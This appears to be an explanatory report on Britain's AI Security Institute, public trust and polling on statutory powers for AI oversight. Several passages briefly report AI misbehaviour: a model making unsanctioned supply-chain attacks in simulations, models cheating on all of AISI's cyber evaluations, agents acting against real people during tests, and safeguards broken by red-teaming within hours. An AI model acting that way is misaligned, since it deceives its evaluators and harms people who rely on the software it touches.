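# Public trust in government AI safety institutes and the role of statutory powers

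## What government AI safety institutes are, and what it means to trust one

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Dangerous abilities might include breaking into computer networks or coaching a novice through making a chemical weapon. Safeguards are measures developers build in to make a model refuse such requests. Britain opened the first institute in November 2023. It concentrates on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a few companies make. It has no legal power to make those companies hand over a model. Whether citizens trust such a body, and whether they would trust it more if it had that power, depends first on what it does and what "trust" means.

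### Why governments began testing

Before 2023, nearly all testing of advanced models for danger took place inside the companies that built them. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Rishi Sunak (2023) gave this as the main reason for a state testing body. He said companies were competing to build the best models fastest and did not always understand what their models might become capable of, so the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He added that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. The founding policy paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), said that developers' safety research followed no common standard of quality and that nobody outside a company could verify the results of its own tests. It also said that some tests require very sensitive knowledge, which governments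 hold and will not share widely.

Sunak supported testing AI models but declined to legislate yet. He saw little sense in writing laws for a technology that the government did not fully understand, so it would build the expertise first. A week later he closed the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and companies had agreed to collaborate on testing new models. The agreement was voluntary, but he expected regulation to need "binding requirements" eventually, according to Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub Rishi Sunak says*.

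The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team inside government that ministers announced in April 2023 and funded with an initial £100 million. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, the last day of the summit. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (the initials AISI fit both names), and it moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* of July 2026. The OECD's AI policy database entry, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), lists the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore as countries that followed the British model. The American institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second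 Act*, count ten countries besides Britain with similar bodies.

### How an evaluation works

An evaluation is a systematic assessment of the properties of an AI system that matter for safety. To carry one out, testers need access to the system. Anyone can download an openly released model, but a closed model runs on computers that its owner controls, so only the owner can give testers access before release, which is usually called pre-deployment access. AISI acknowledged in its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) that it could not test every model. It chose models by estimated risk, based partly on how much computing power was used to train them and partly on how easily people would be able to get them.

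The simplest test is an automated set of questions. In one early exercise, AISI staff put 101 microbiology questions to models from 2021 to 2023 and saw accuracy rise from about 5% to 60%. Such scores give a rough measure of ability across a whole field and help testers decide where to look more closely. They often do this by red-teaming, in which specialists spend time trying to get dangerous help from a model or break its safeguards. When AISI did this with the company Faculty AI, simple prompts broke a model's safeguards immediately, and more elaborate methods took only a couple of hours.

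A high score on microbiology questions does not show that a model makes anybody more dangerous, because people may be able to find the same facts with a web search. AISI therefore also plans human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with the model to what they can do with existing tools. Agent evaluations test models that can act as well as answer. The testers give the model a long task and tools such as a web browser, and watch how far it gets.

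AISI gives companies feedback that they can use to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. It also gives officials evidence for policy, but it publishes only some of its findings. It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests, and it withholds material that touches on commercial secrets or national security. Some of what it does publish is unwelcome to the company concerned. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. But the public may never learn of a weakness that testers find before release and the company then repairs, so the published findings may not include the institute's most useful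 work.

A test that finds no problems also doesn't mean the model is safe. Testers can fail to draw out an ability the model has, and models can invalidate a test by cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Why a testing institute is not a regulator

A regulator applies rules and can act against a company that breaks them, for instance by demanding documents or stopping a sale. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology stated at the outset that AISI "is not a regulator". AISI does not pass or fail the models it evaluates, set conditions on their release, or certify them as safe. It takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model, and has described its role as "a secondary check".

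Suppose AISI's testers found that a new model could guide an amateur through a serious cyberattack. They could tell the company, warn ministers and perhaps publish. The company would still decide whether to delay the model, unless the government had some other way to intervene. Even the testing depends on the company's consent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI relies on companies' goodwill, and that this goodwill looked unreliable in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked them to hold back new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days.

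### Awareness, favourability, trust and trustworthiness

Polls about public institutions measure several things, including awareness, favourability and trust, which are easy to confuse. Awareness means having heard of a body or, in a stronger sense, knowing what it does. Favourability is general approval. Pollsters often report it as net favourability, the percentage favourable minus the percentage unfavourable, so a body that 30% of people like and 10% dislike scores plus 20, even if the other 60% don't know what it is. Trust is the willingness to rely on a body's judgement or action without checking it oneself. People can approve of an institute without relying on it for anything.

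All of these are facts about the public, whereas trustworthiness depends on whether the body deserves that reliance because it is competent, honest and able to act. Opinion polls cannot establish trustworthiness, since respondents can report only how trustworthy the body seems to them.

Trust is hard to measure. In their review of surveys, *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) treat it as a construct, meaning something abstract that researchers cannot observe and have to infer from questions about, for example, another party's competence or integrity. They also warn that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do. Survey answers about trust in an institute therefore don't show whether people rely on it.

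*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), an influential paper in management research, defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions in the expectation that it will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control it. In the model, this willingness depends on how the truster sees the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the set of skills and characteristics that give the party influence within a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do the truster good, apart from any profit to itself. Integrity is keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable. A party can have some of these qualities and lack others, and a perceived lack of any one may undermine trust. A junior employee might know that a senior colleague is brilliant and honest but still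 not confess a mistake to him, because the colleague has no particular attachment to her and might use the information for the good of the firm.

Ability in this model is specific to a domain, so "do you trust AISI?" is an incomplete question. Somebody could trust the institute to measure an AI model's hacking skill accurately but not to keep a dangerous model off the market. The definition of ability also mentions influence, so legal powers could reasonably count towards it, because a body that can demand a model has more influence than one that has to ask. It is much less clear that powers would add to an institute's benevolence or integrity, and a dishonest institute would be worse if it had strong powers.

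Mayer and colleagues also separate trust from cooperation. People will cooperate with someone they distrust if a third party would punish cheating, because the threat removes most of the risk. Legal control over AI companies might work the same way, by letting people use AI products without having to trust the firms behind them. But people would then have to trust whoever held that control.

The model does not transfer perfectly, because it was designed for two identifiable parties within an organisation who come to know each other through their dealings. A citizen has no such dealings with a government laboratory. Benevolence, which in the original model is close to personal attachment, has to be broadened to mean putting the public's safety ahead of the interests of companies and ministers.

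Mayer and colleagues explain when people trust, while the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2013), in *How to trust intelligently*, considers when they should. She calls the aim of having more trust in society "a stupid aim". She argues that sensible people want to trust those who deserve it and mistrust those who don't, and that trust is well placed in matters where the other party is reliable, competent and honest. In another talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she gives the example of people who trusted the fraudulent financier Bernard Madoff too much and placed their savings with him.

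On this view, a rise in an institute's poll ratings is good news only if the institute deserves it. O'Neill's argument also gives a way to judge proposals for raising trust. Gresham College's lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* argues that audits are properly linked to trust only because a good audit reveals whether somebody is trustworthy, which gives other people a reason to trust or to refuse. The same would hold for legal powers. If Parliament gave AISI the power to inspect companies, any reassurance this gave the public would be worth having only if the inspections were good.

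### Three cases that pull the terms apart

A competent body that nobody has heard of may be entirely trustworthy, but the public neither trusts nor distrusts it. This hardly matters for much of its work, because the officials and engineers who use its evaluations directly know it well. But Sunak promised more than good evaluations when he said that the British people should have "peace of mind", and an unknown body cannot provide that. Few voters would defend it, either, if a later government wanted to close it.

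A popular body that cannot act on what it finds is more troubling, because the polls would look good. Whether the public's trust is well placed depends on what people trust the body to do. They may be right to rely on it for honest reporting, but if they take its existence to mean that somebody will stop a dangerous model, they are wrong, and better ratings would mean more people making that mistake. In a reaction to Sunak's speech published by the Science Media Centre, one expert complained that the plan was to identify problems "without any actual mechanism to limit their potential harm". This is somewhat overstated, since a company that learns of a weakness can fix it, and publication puts some pressure on a company that would rather not. But neither mechanism works when the company cares more about its release date than about the finding. The British government never hid these limits.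 Anyone who knew what AISI does would know that it cannot block a release, so a mistaken belief that it can is a failure of awareness in the stronger sense.

AI companies can also trust a body that citizens do not. The UK government's press release for the launch, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, carried warm statements from senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. These are weak evidence of trust, because a government chooses the quotations in its own press release. The companies' willingness to share models is better evidence, and Sunak had already boasted that they "trusted the UK with privileged access". A company that shows outsiders an unreleased product makes itself vulnerable and needs their discretion, whereas citizens need the institute to be candid. The confidentiality that earns a company's trust may therefore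 weaken the public's, since people could suspect regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees. Trust from companies does not prove capture, because a scrupulous institute that kept its promises would earn it too. Findings such as the one about GPT-6 Astra count against the suspicion, but only for people who have come across them.

### How people judge a body they do not know

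Few citizens will ever read an evaluation, but they can still form a view of an unfamiliar institute from what they already believe. Mayer and colleagues argue that before people have any information about another party, their trust depends on their general willingness to trust. For a public body, the nearest equivalent is trust in government, together with whatever the body's name suggests. "Safety" or "security" may sound reassuring, and "institute" may sound expert. A name can also suggest powers that the body does not have.

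Low trust in government puts an AI safety institute at a disadvantage from the start. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in which 68% of British adults had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. In 2023, 66% of the British public and 63% of the American public believed that government regulators did not understand new technologies well enough to regulate them. Technology companies did no better, with only 18% of British adults confident that they would develop AI responsibly, so a public body might still benefit from the comparison. These questions were about governments and regulators in general, and someone could easily have a low opinion of ministers and a higher one of government scientists.

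People can also learn from a body's visible conduct, either directly or through journalists and experts who follow it. According to Mayer and colleagues, integrity should matter most at this early stage, because people can learn about it from third parties, while a sense of the other party's benevolence takes longer to form. For an institute, relevant conduct would include publishing results that embarrass a company or admitting its own errors. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), for example, describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after AI agents in one of them acted against real people, and what it changed before resuming. This account might lower a reader's opinion of AISI's competence while increasing their trust in its honesty.

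Judging an institute by its name is quick, but a good institute and a bad one with the same name would get the same verdict. The well-placed trust that O'Neill has in mind requires evidence of how an institute behaves, and AISI's confidentiality limits that evidence. Legal powers might affect judgements based on either name or conduct. People may assume that an official body has such powers, whether or not it does, or they may see it use them against a company and judge it on that.

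Public confidence in an AI safety institute could come from legal powers, which would let the institute insist on seeing a model and act on what it found. It could also come from voluntary standing, meaning influence that rests on expertise, reputation and agreements that companies may leave. Or it could come from something else, such as independence from ministers and companies, or how people feel about government, in which case new powers might make little difference.

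## What the British public says about the AI Security Institute

In late 2025, YouGov asked almost 3,000 UK adults how favourably they viewed AISI and a list of better-known institutions and politicians. More than half had no view of AISI. Among the rest, unfavourable views outnumbered favourable ones, and AISI was rated well below "independent regulators". *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) takes that gap as a sign that the public wants a watchdog with legal powers. The ratings are valuable because the poll named AISI, but they can't support that conclusion.

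### The survey

Daniel Stone directs Diffusion, which published the report in June 2026. Diffusion ran the survey with CPS Insights, and YouGov collected the answers online between 27 November and 19 December 2025. The 2,911 respondents included 250 extra Black adults, 250 extra Asian adults and 400 extra voters from constituencies won by less than three percentage points in 2024. Oversampling lets researchers look closely at small groups, but it makes the sample as a whole less representative of the country. Stone corrected for this by giving less weight to answers from over-represented groups and more to those from under-represented groups. Respondents who would not give their ethnicity or education received no weight, which left a weighted base of 2,774.

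The Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic funder, paid for the work. Stone states that the foundation had no role in the design, analysis or conclusions. He urges political parties to commit to an independent AI regulator with statutory powers, and he advises campaigners to talk about an "independent watchdog" instead of AISI. His position is no reason to doubt the numbers, but his advice relies on the comparison between AISI and regulators, so it is worth checking how far that comparison supports it.

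Respondents gave these ratings when AISI was still a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The interviews ended seven months before AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, and nine months before it published its findings on GPT-6 Astra and temporarily lost access to new American models.

### How AISI scored

Respondents rated eighteen people and organisations. The table shows AISI and three comparisons. The last column gives the favourable share, excluding respondents who were unsure.

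| | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unsure | Net | Favourable, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent regulators | 50% | 24% | 26% | +26 | 68% |
| AI Security Institute | 19% | 27% | 54% | −8 | 41% |
| Your local government | 33% | 54% | 14% | −21 | 38% |
| AI technology companies | 30% | 54% | 16% | −24 | 36% |

Regulators had the best net score of any institution, ahead of the police on +19. AISI had by far the most "unsure" answers, with business lobby groups next among institutions at 37%. Only 4% of people were very favourable towards AISI, compared with 9% for regulators.

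Much of AISI's 16-point lead in net score over the companies it tests comes from counting "unsure" answers as zero. A body that few people can rate will therefore score near zero, whatever those people think of it. Since 46% of respondents expressed a view of AISI, its score had to be between −46 and +46. Among people with a view, 41% (19 out of 46) were favourable, only slightly more than for the AI companies. The equivalent figure for regulators is 68% (50 out of 74).

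The two calculations measure different things, so neither is the correct one. The net score shows how much goodwill a body has across the whole population, which matters if a government wants to abolish it. The share among people with a view shows which way existing opinion leans, but it is a poor predictor of what everyone else would think if they learned more, because people with a view may differ from those without one.

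### How precise the scores are

Stone's margin of error of 2.7 points either way applies to a single percentage near 50%, so a net score needs its own calculation. If each favourable respondent scores +1, each unfavourable respondent −1 and everyone else 0, the net score is the average of these scores. With *f* as the favourable share and *u* as the unfavourable share, the variance of the scores is *f* + *u* − (*f* − *u*)². For AISI this is 0.46 − 0.0064, or about 0.45, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.67.

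The margin of error is 1.96 times the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size. Weighting makes a survey less precise, because a few unusual answers can move the result when some people count for much more than others. The sample size in the formula should therefore be smaller than the 2,774 people surveyed. A simple random sample of 2,774 would have a margin of 1.9 points on a figure of 50%. Stone's margin is 2.7 points, which corresponds to a simple random sample of about 1,300. With that sample size, AISI's net score is −8, give or take 3.6 points, and the regulators' score is +26, give or take 4.4.

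Sampling error alone is unlikely to have turned a neutral or positive opinion of AISI into a negative one, and it is far too small to explain a gap of 34 points. Among people with a view, 41% were favourable, with a margin of error of about four points, so that figure is also below half even at the top of its range.

These margins assume random sampling, but online panels consist of people who have agreed to answer surveys, and the margins don't account for how they differ from people who haven't. The sample also seems to include too few Conservative voters, since 14.7% of respondents recalled voting Conservative in 2024, compared with 23.7% in the actual result. Stone attributes such differences to faulty memory, a known problem, and did not weight by past vote. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger than the margins suggest, though it would have to be very large to close the gap with regulators.

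### Obscurity or hostility

Stone writes that AISI's score "reflects obscurity more than hostility", and the comparison with regulators supports this well. The two had almost the same share of critics, 27% for AISI and 24% for regulators. Nearly all of the 34-point gap between their scores comes from favourable answers, which were 31 points lower for AISI.

Obscurity can explain why the score is close to zero, but not why it is below zero, because people without a view count neither for nor against the institute. Something else must explain why 59% of those who gave a view gave an unfavourable one.

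AISI's net score would fall to −17 if undecided people formed opinions and split the same way as those who already have a view of it, but rise to +11 if they split the same way as people with a view of regulators. For AISI to match the regulators' 68%, nine out of ten undecided people would have to favour it. Publicity alone might therefore help or hurt AISI, and these ratings don't show which.

### Who likes AISI and who does not

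Stone sorted the respondents into six groups using latent class analysis, a statistical method for identifying people with similar patterns of answers. The groups differ greatly in their net opinion of AISI.

| Group | Share of adults | AISI | Independent regulators | AI technology companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 16.3% | +27 | +37 | +47 |
| Hopeful Regulators | 12.8% | +18 | +34 | +37 |
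| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16.3% | −2 | +44 | −49 |
| Uncertain Middle | 11.1% | −22 | +7 | −38 |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24.1% | −23 | +21 | −40 |
| Alarmed Populists | 19.5% | −33 | +13 | −73 |

The two groups that like AISI are also the only two that like AI companies. They use AI heavily, are the most excited about it, and have the most faith in the government's ability to control it. The Alarmed Populists, 97% of whom are concerned about AI's future, like AISI least. One might have expected AISI to appeal more to people who fear AI, since it looks for dangers in AI models.

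The Disengaged Traditionalists are the oldest group, and only 31% of them have ever used an AI tool. Their net score for AISI was −23, which means that at least 23% of them rated it unfavourably. It is unlikely that so many people with so little interest in AI had followed the work of a specialist laboratory, so they were probably reacting to "AI" in its name. The Pragmatic Sceptics, who use AI heavily and worry about it, seem to have distinguished AISI from the companies. They were strongly against the companies but almost evenly divided on AISI.

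Stone built the groups from attitudes to AI, so any organisation with "AI" in its name was likely to divide them. The samples are small. If a similar share of each group had a view, the margins of error are about 7 to 10 points, so the scores of −22 and −23 are indistinguishable, but the 60-point gap between the Market Optimists and the Alarmed Populists is too large to be explained by sampling error.

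### Opinions about unfamiliar things

Pollsters use the term "non-attitude" for an answer from someone who had no opinion until they were asked. For *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the government should repeal the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which did not exist. About a third gave an opinion anyway. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had one.

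People who answer such questions may assume that the interviewer is asking about something real and work out a reply from whatever the question contains, rather than lie or choose at random. When *The Washington Post* repeated the exercise in 1995, it told some respondents that President Clinton wanted to repeal the act and others that Republicans in Congress did. Respondents knew nothing about the act, so they relied on their opinions of Clinton, and their answers divided along party lines.

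For people who have never heard of AISI, rating it is much like rating an institution that doesn't exist. They can still react to any of the words "AI", "security" and "institute" in its name, and a respondent working down a list of eighteen names has little reason to consider whether that reaction amounts to an opinion. The pattern across Stone's six groups is what one would expect if many people answered this way.

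Bishop's figure of one third does not apply directly to Stone's survey. It came from interviews that did not invite people to say they had no opinion, whereas more than half of Stone's respondents said they were unsure about AISI. Some people who would otherwise have guessed probably chose that answer instead. But nobody knows how many of the remaining 46% had a considered view, and if most did not, AISI's score of −8 reflects reactions to its name more than its reputation.

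Non-attitudes still have consequences, because a minister who announces new powers for AISI will be speaking to people who react to its name in this way. But these opinions are shallow, and a single news story could change them.

### Why "unsure" does not measure awareness

Stone calls the 54% figure consistent with AISI being "virtually unknown to the public", but it would also be consistent with AISI being quite well known. Some people may have heard of AISI, and even read its reports, without having decided whether they approve of it, while others may have rated it without ever having heard of it. Awareness could therefore be higher or lower than the 46% who gave a view.

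DSIT (2026) surveyed 30,698 people between November 2025 and March 2026 and found that 97% had at least heard of AI. That does not mean they had heard of the institute, because people can know about ChatGPT without knowing that a government body tests the model behind it.

A pollster has to measure awareness of AISI before asking any question that describes it. The simplest way is to show people a list of bodies and ask which they have heard of. Because some will claim to recognise anything plausible, the list should include an invented body, perhaps a "National AI Inspectorate". Suppose 30% of people recognised AISI and 20% recognised the invented body. If 20% of those who had never heard of AISI also claimed to recognise it, true awareness would be only 12.5%, since 12.5% plus a fifth of the other 87.5% makes 30%. A follow-up question could then test whether people know more than the name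 by asking what AISI does and whether it can stop a company releasing a model.

In April 2026 Stone moderated five online focus groups, with 48 participants in all, and asked whether they could name a person they trusted on AI. Nobody could. One participant answered, "Nobody I'd point my mum to." Another, an NHS scientist, complained that "there's no Brian Cox for AI", meaning a popular broadcaster who could explain AI as Cox explains physics.

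This finding concerns individuals, so a participant could admire AISI and still be unable to name anyone who worked there. Focus groups are also too small to represent the public, and Stone held none specifically for the Market Optimists, the group that likes AISI best. But the finding bears on how AISI might become better known. Most people would have to hear about its work from somebody they already listen to, and if they can't think of anyone, even excellent work may do little for AISI's standing with the public. Stone proposes funding a range of popular voices on AI, which he contrasts with founding "another institute".

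### Why the gap does not show a demand for powers

Stone argues that the gap between AISI and regulators matters because AISI lacks statutory powers. He reads the gap as a "strong preference" for an independent regulator over AISI in its present form. But respondents rated the two separately rather than choosing between them, and the two survey items differ in at least five ways besides legal powers.

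AISI is a particular body, while "independent regulators" is a category. People rating a category can think of any examples they like, and will usually think of ones they know. In *Public attitudes to data and AI*, a survey for the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), trust in regulators to use data for the benefit of society rose from 51% in 2022 to 56% in 2023. Between the two surveys, the question had begun to name specific regulators, and CDEI acknowledged that the new wording may have contributed to the rise. If the names did help, it was presumably because people recognised them. People have much less to base an answer on when a name is unfamiliar, as AISI's is.

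Stone also described the regulators, but not the AI Security Institute, as "independent", a word that tends to make whatever it describes more appealing. According to Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*, 89% of respondents in a British survey considered it important that AI regulation be independent, and only 1% thought this not important at all. Regulators might have scored lower without the adjective, and an "independent AI Security Institute" might have scored higher.

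The word "AI" may also affect how people rate the institute. In Stone's survey, 69% of adults were concerned about AI's future and 19% were excited. The phrase "independent regulators" doesn't mention AI, so respondents could rate them while thinking about water companies or banks. Small changes to a label can have large effects. Adding "US" to "AI technology companies" lowered the net score from −24 to −33 overall, and by about 30 points among the Hopeful Regulators.

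The word "security" in AISI's name might reassure people or make them think of surveillance. Disengaged Traditionalists rate the police at +32 and AISI at −23, so if the word gives AISI any of the respect they have for the police, the effect is too small to offset their unfavourable view of it. Familiarity is also a factor. Twice as many people were unsure about AISI as about regulators, and that alone would keep its favourable share down.

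Any of these could account for part of the gap. Legal powers could too, but only if respondents knew or assumed that regulators have them and AISI does not. Widespread knowledge of AISI's legal position seems very unlikely, since 54% of people could not rate the institute, and some respondents may have assumed that it had such powers. Others may have sensed that an institute is weaker than a regulator and rated it lower for that reason, but the survey cannot separate this effect from the other possible causes.

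Other results that appear to show support for a stronger AISI may not reflect opinions of the institute itself. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, a web summary of the survey, says 78% of people want "the AI Security Institute, or similar" to have real powers, but the statement that respondents chose was about powers for "the government" and did not mention AISI. A YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI did name AISI, and 74% supported making it a regulator (*2025 Poll Results*, 2025). If both surveys represent the same public, at least 28% of people backed new powers for a body they had no opinion of. They presumably supported the idea of an AI regulator and would have supported it under another name.

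### A question that could isolate the effect

A split-sample experiment is the standard way to test how a question's wording affects the answers. The pollster randomly assigns respondents to groups and gives each group a different version of the question. The groups should otherwise be alike, so any difference in their answers beyond sampling error comes from the wording. Stone used this method elsewhere in the same survey, asking one group how important it was for Britain to develop its own AI and another the same question with the words "rather than relying on technologies from the United States" added. The share answering "very" or "extremely" important was ten points higher in the second group.

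A survey could test the effect of legal powers by first giving all respondents the same short description of AISI's work. Half would then read about a plan to require companies to let AISI test each new model and to allow it to block releases. The other half would read about a plan to let companies decide whether AISI tests their models and to give it no power to block releases. Calling both versions plans avoids misinforming half the respondents about current law. The name and the rest of the description would stay the same, so only the powers could explain a difference in responses.

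The same experiment could test independence. Half of each group would read that ministers would direct the institute's work, and the other half that ministers could not. Comparing the resulting four versions would show whether powers raise confidence by themselves or only when ministers cannot direct the institute's work. A further split could replace the name "AI Security Institute" with "AI Regulator" to measure the effect of the name. For comparison, one more group should see only the name, as in Stone's survey.

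The experiment should measure trust as well as favourability, with a question such as, "If this body reported that a new AI model was safe to release, how willing would you be to rely on its judgement?" It should also include a "don't know" option. At the end, the pollster could ask respondents whether the body they read about could block a release. If half answered wrongly, a weak result might mean only that people had skimmed the description.

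Such an experiment could be moderate in size. With the equivalent of 2,000 simple random respondents, split evenly between the two descriptions of powers, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true 11-point difference in net score. That would probably be enough to detect the effect of powers if they explained at least a third of the 34-point gap between AISI and regulators. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 9,000 people.

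## Polls on compulsory testing and government powers

In most polls on AI policy, pollsters ask people what they want done, not what they think of the body that would do it. The answers are far more one-sided than opinions of AISI. Since 2023, pollsters have found that between 58% and 89% of British adults favour government testing, an AI regulator or a power to stop dangerous systems, and many American results fall in the same range. The range is wide mainly because the pollsters asked different questions. None of them asked whether people would trust an institute that had these powers.

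### British polls since 2023

In October 2023, three weeks before AISI opened, the polling company Deltapoll interviewed 10,163 adults online in nine countries. The British government commissioned the poll, and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* reports the results. The national samples ranged from 1,090 people in the UK to 1,164 in Germany.

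Deltapoll asked how far people agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI to ensure that it is safe. Most people agreed in every country, from 59% in Japan to 76% in the UK and Singapore. The poll also asked whether people would support a government-backed AI safety institute that evaluated powerful AI. Support was lower, ranging from 51% in Japan to 65% in Italy, with 62% in the UK. Canada, France, Germany, Singapore, South Korea and the United States also fell within that range.

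Worry about AI did not reliably predict these answers. Italy, where support for an institute was highest, was one of three countries where more people thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks than thought the reverse. Japan, where support was lowest, was one of six where more people thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

In January 2025, YouGov asked 2,344 UK adults about AISI by name in an online poll for ControlAI, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. Mandatory testing of advanced models by AISI was supported by 82%, monitoring of large clusters of computers by 76%, making AISI a regulator by 74% and a licensing regime by 71%. According to TIME's *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*, 87% backed a law that would make developers prove their systems safe before release, and 60% would outlaw "smarter-than-human" AI.

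Support for mandatory testing (82%) was 20 points higher than support for an institute in 2023 (62%), but this gap is weak evidence that people value legal powers. The two polls had different sponsors and questions, and they were 15 months apart, during which many more people started using AI.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, has run two large surveys with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They carried out the first in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports on the second, of 3,513 UK residents. In that survey, 88% said it was important for the state or a regulator to be able to halt any AI product "deemed to pose a risk of serious harm to the public". Over 75% wanted the government or independent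 regulators, rather than private companies alone, to oversee AI safety. The share who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% in the first survey to 72% in the second.

The Ada Lovelace Institute polled another 1,928 UK adults in September 2025. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports that 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. Yet in the larger survey less than a year earlier, only 58% believed that an independent regulator should ensure AI safety, according to NatCen, a social research organisation. Opinion is unlikely to have moved 31 points in that time. More likely, people in the earlier survey were choosing between several bodies, so those who preferred the government did not count towards the 58%. The later poll offered a single proposal that few people have reason to dislike.

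### American polls

American pollsters have paid more attention to who should do the testing. Gallup asked about it for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an organisation concerned with America's technological position against its rivals. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 72% of adults wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release. Only 48% wanted the government to do so, and 37% wanted each company to test its own. (These add up to more than 100%, so people could evidently choose more than one.)

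Independent experts led the government by 24 points in Gallup's American poll and led a government-backed institute by 14 points in Deltapoll's British sample. It is hard to know where an AI safety institute fits in the Gallup question, because its experts are independent of the companies but work for the government. Someone who chose "independent experts" might approve of CAISI or might think it the wrong sort of body.

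Almost everyone in the Gallup survey (97%) agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, but they disagreed about who should write them. Some 54% wanted the government to write the rules, 53% wanted companies to agree on a shared set, and only 16% would let each company write its own. Many Americans evidently see some merit in companies cooperating on rules, an option that British pollsters have rarely offered.

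Several more American polls appeared in autumn 2026, after a series of security breaches by AI agents. Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), 91% thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and 81% put safety ahead of innovation. A large majority would require companies to meet independent safety benchmarks even if this slowed development. President Trump announced two days after the interviews ended that the industry would police itself through voluntary measures, including outside safety assessments, so the poll does not measure opinion of that agreement.

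Around the same time, a Harris poll for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies found that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI (MediaPost, *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation*, 2026). In July, Baeza Garcia's *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (2026) had reported similar support for a federal AI agency and for a government-designed test of AI systems.

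### The forced choices in the Diffusion survey

Diffusion's late 2025 survey, in which AISI scored −8, also asked people to choose between opposing statements. In one pair, 85% agreed more with a call for "strong laws to force companies to make AI safe and secure", while 10% agreed more with a call to "trust companies to innovate responsibly" and keep the government from getting in the way with more rules.

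In another pair, one statement called for government powers to "investigate, audit, and, if necessary, halt risky AI systems" made by large technology firms. The other was that Britain should "trust leading AI companies to manage safety voluntarily" so that bureaucracy would not slow innovation. Respondents preferred the first by 78% to 10%. Stone labels this result "AISI Oversight" in his chart, although neither statement mentioned the institute.

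The report also gives two net margins for this question, +68 in the policy chapter and +57 in the messaging chapter. Stone does not explain the difference, but readers can work it out from his percentages. Respondents could prefer a statement strongly or moderately, or only lean towards it. They also answered the question twice, the second time after seeing information about how favourably people view AI companies.

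The first time, 43% of respondents strongly preferred government powers and 20% moderately preferred them, for a total of 63%. The net margin was +57, so 6% must have strongly or moderately preferred the voluntary approach. Another 12% were unsure. The remaining 19% must have leaned one way or the other, and the margin excludes them. The second time, the margin was +62, calculated the same way.

The +68 is 78% minus 10%. Those two figures and the 11% who were unsure add up to 99%, so they must include the leaners. They also seem to be averages of the two rounds of answers. In the policy chapter, 44% are strongly in favour, which is between the 43% in the first round and the 46% in the second. A copyright question fits the same pattern, with 32% and 40% in the two rounds and 36% in the policy chapter. Counting leaners explains most of the 11-point gap between +57 and +68, and averaging explains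 the rest.

Both margins are valid, but +57 is the better guide to firm opinion because it excludes weak preferences and comes from people who had not yet seen the extra information. The 78% figure is still reasonably reliable. If the leaners split in the first round as they did overall, about 77% favoured or leaned towards government powers before seeing that information.

Diffusion also tested an argument for giving AISI statutory independence and the power to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems. People listened to a recording and moved a slider between 0 and 100 to show how persuasive they found it. Ratings rose by 11 to 18 points in all six of Stone's groups when the speaker reached the proposal, and afterwards people gave the message an average of 72.7. The other four messages scored between 67.1 and 75.4, and the highest-rated was about copyright. People seem to have found most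 of what they heard fairly persuasive, so the ratings are weak evidence that powers in particular appealed to them. The recording also proposed independence and powers together, so the ratings cannot show which of them people liked.

### How the wording affects the result

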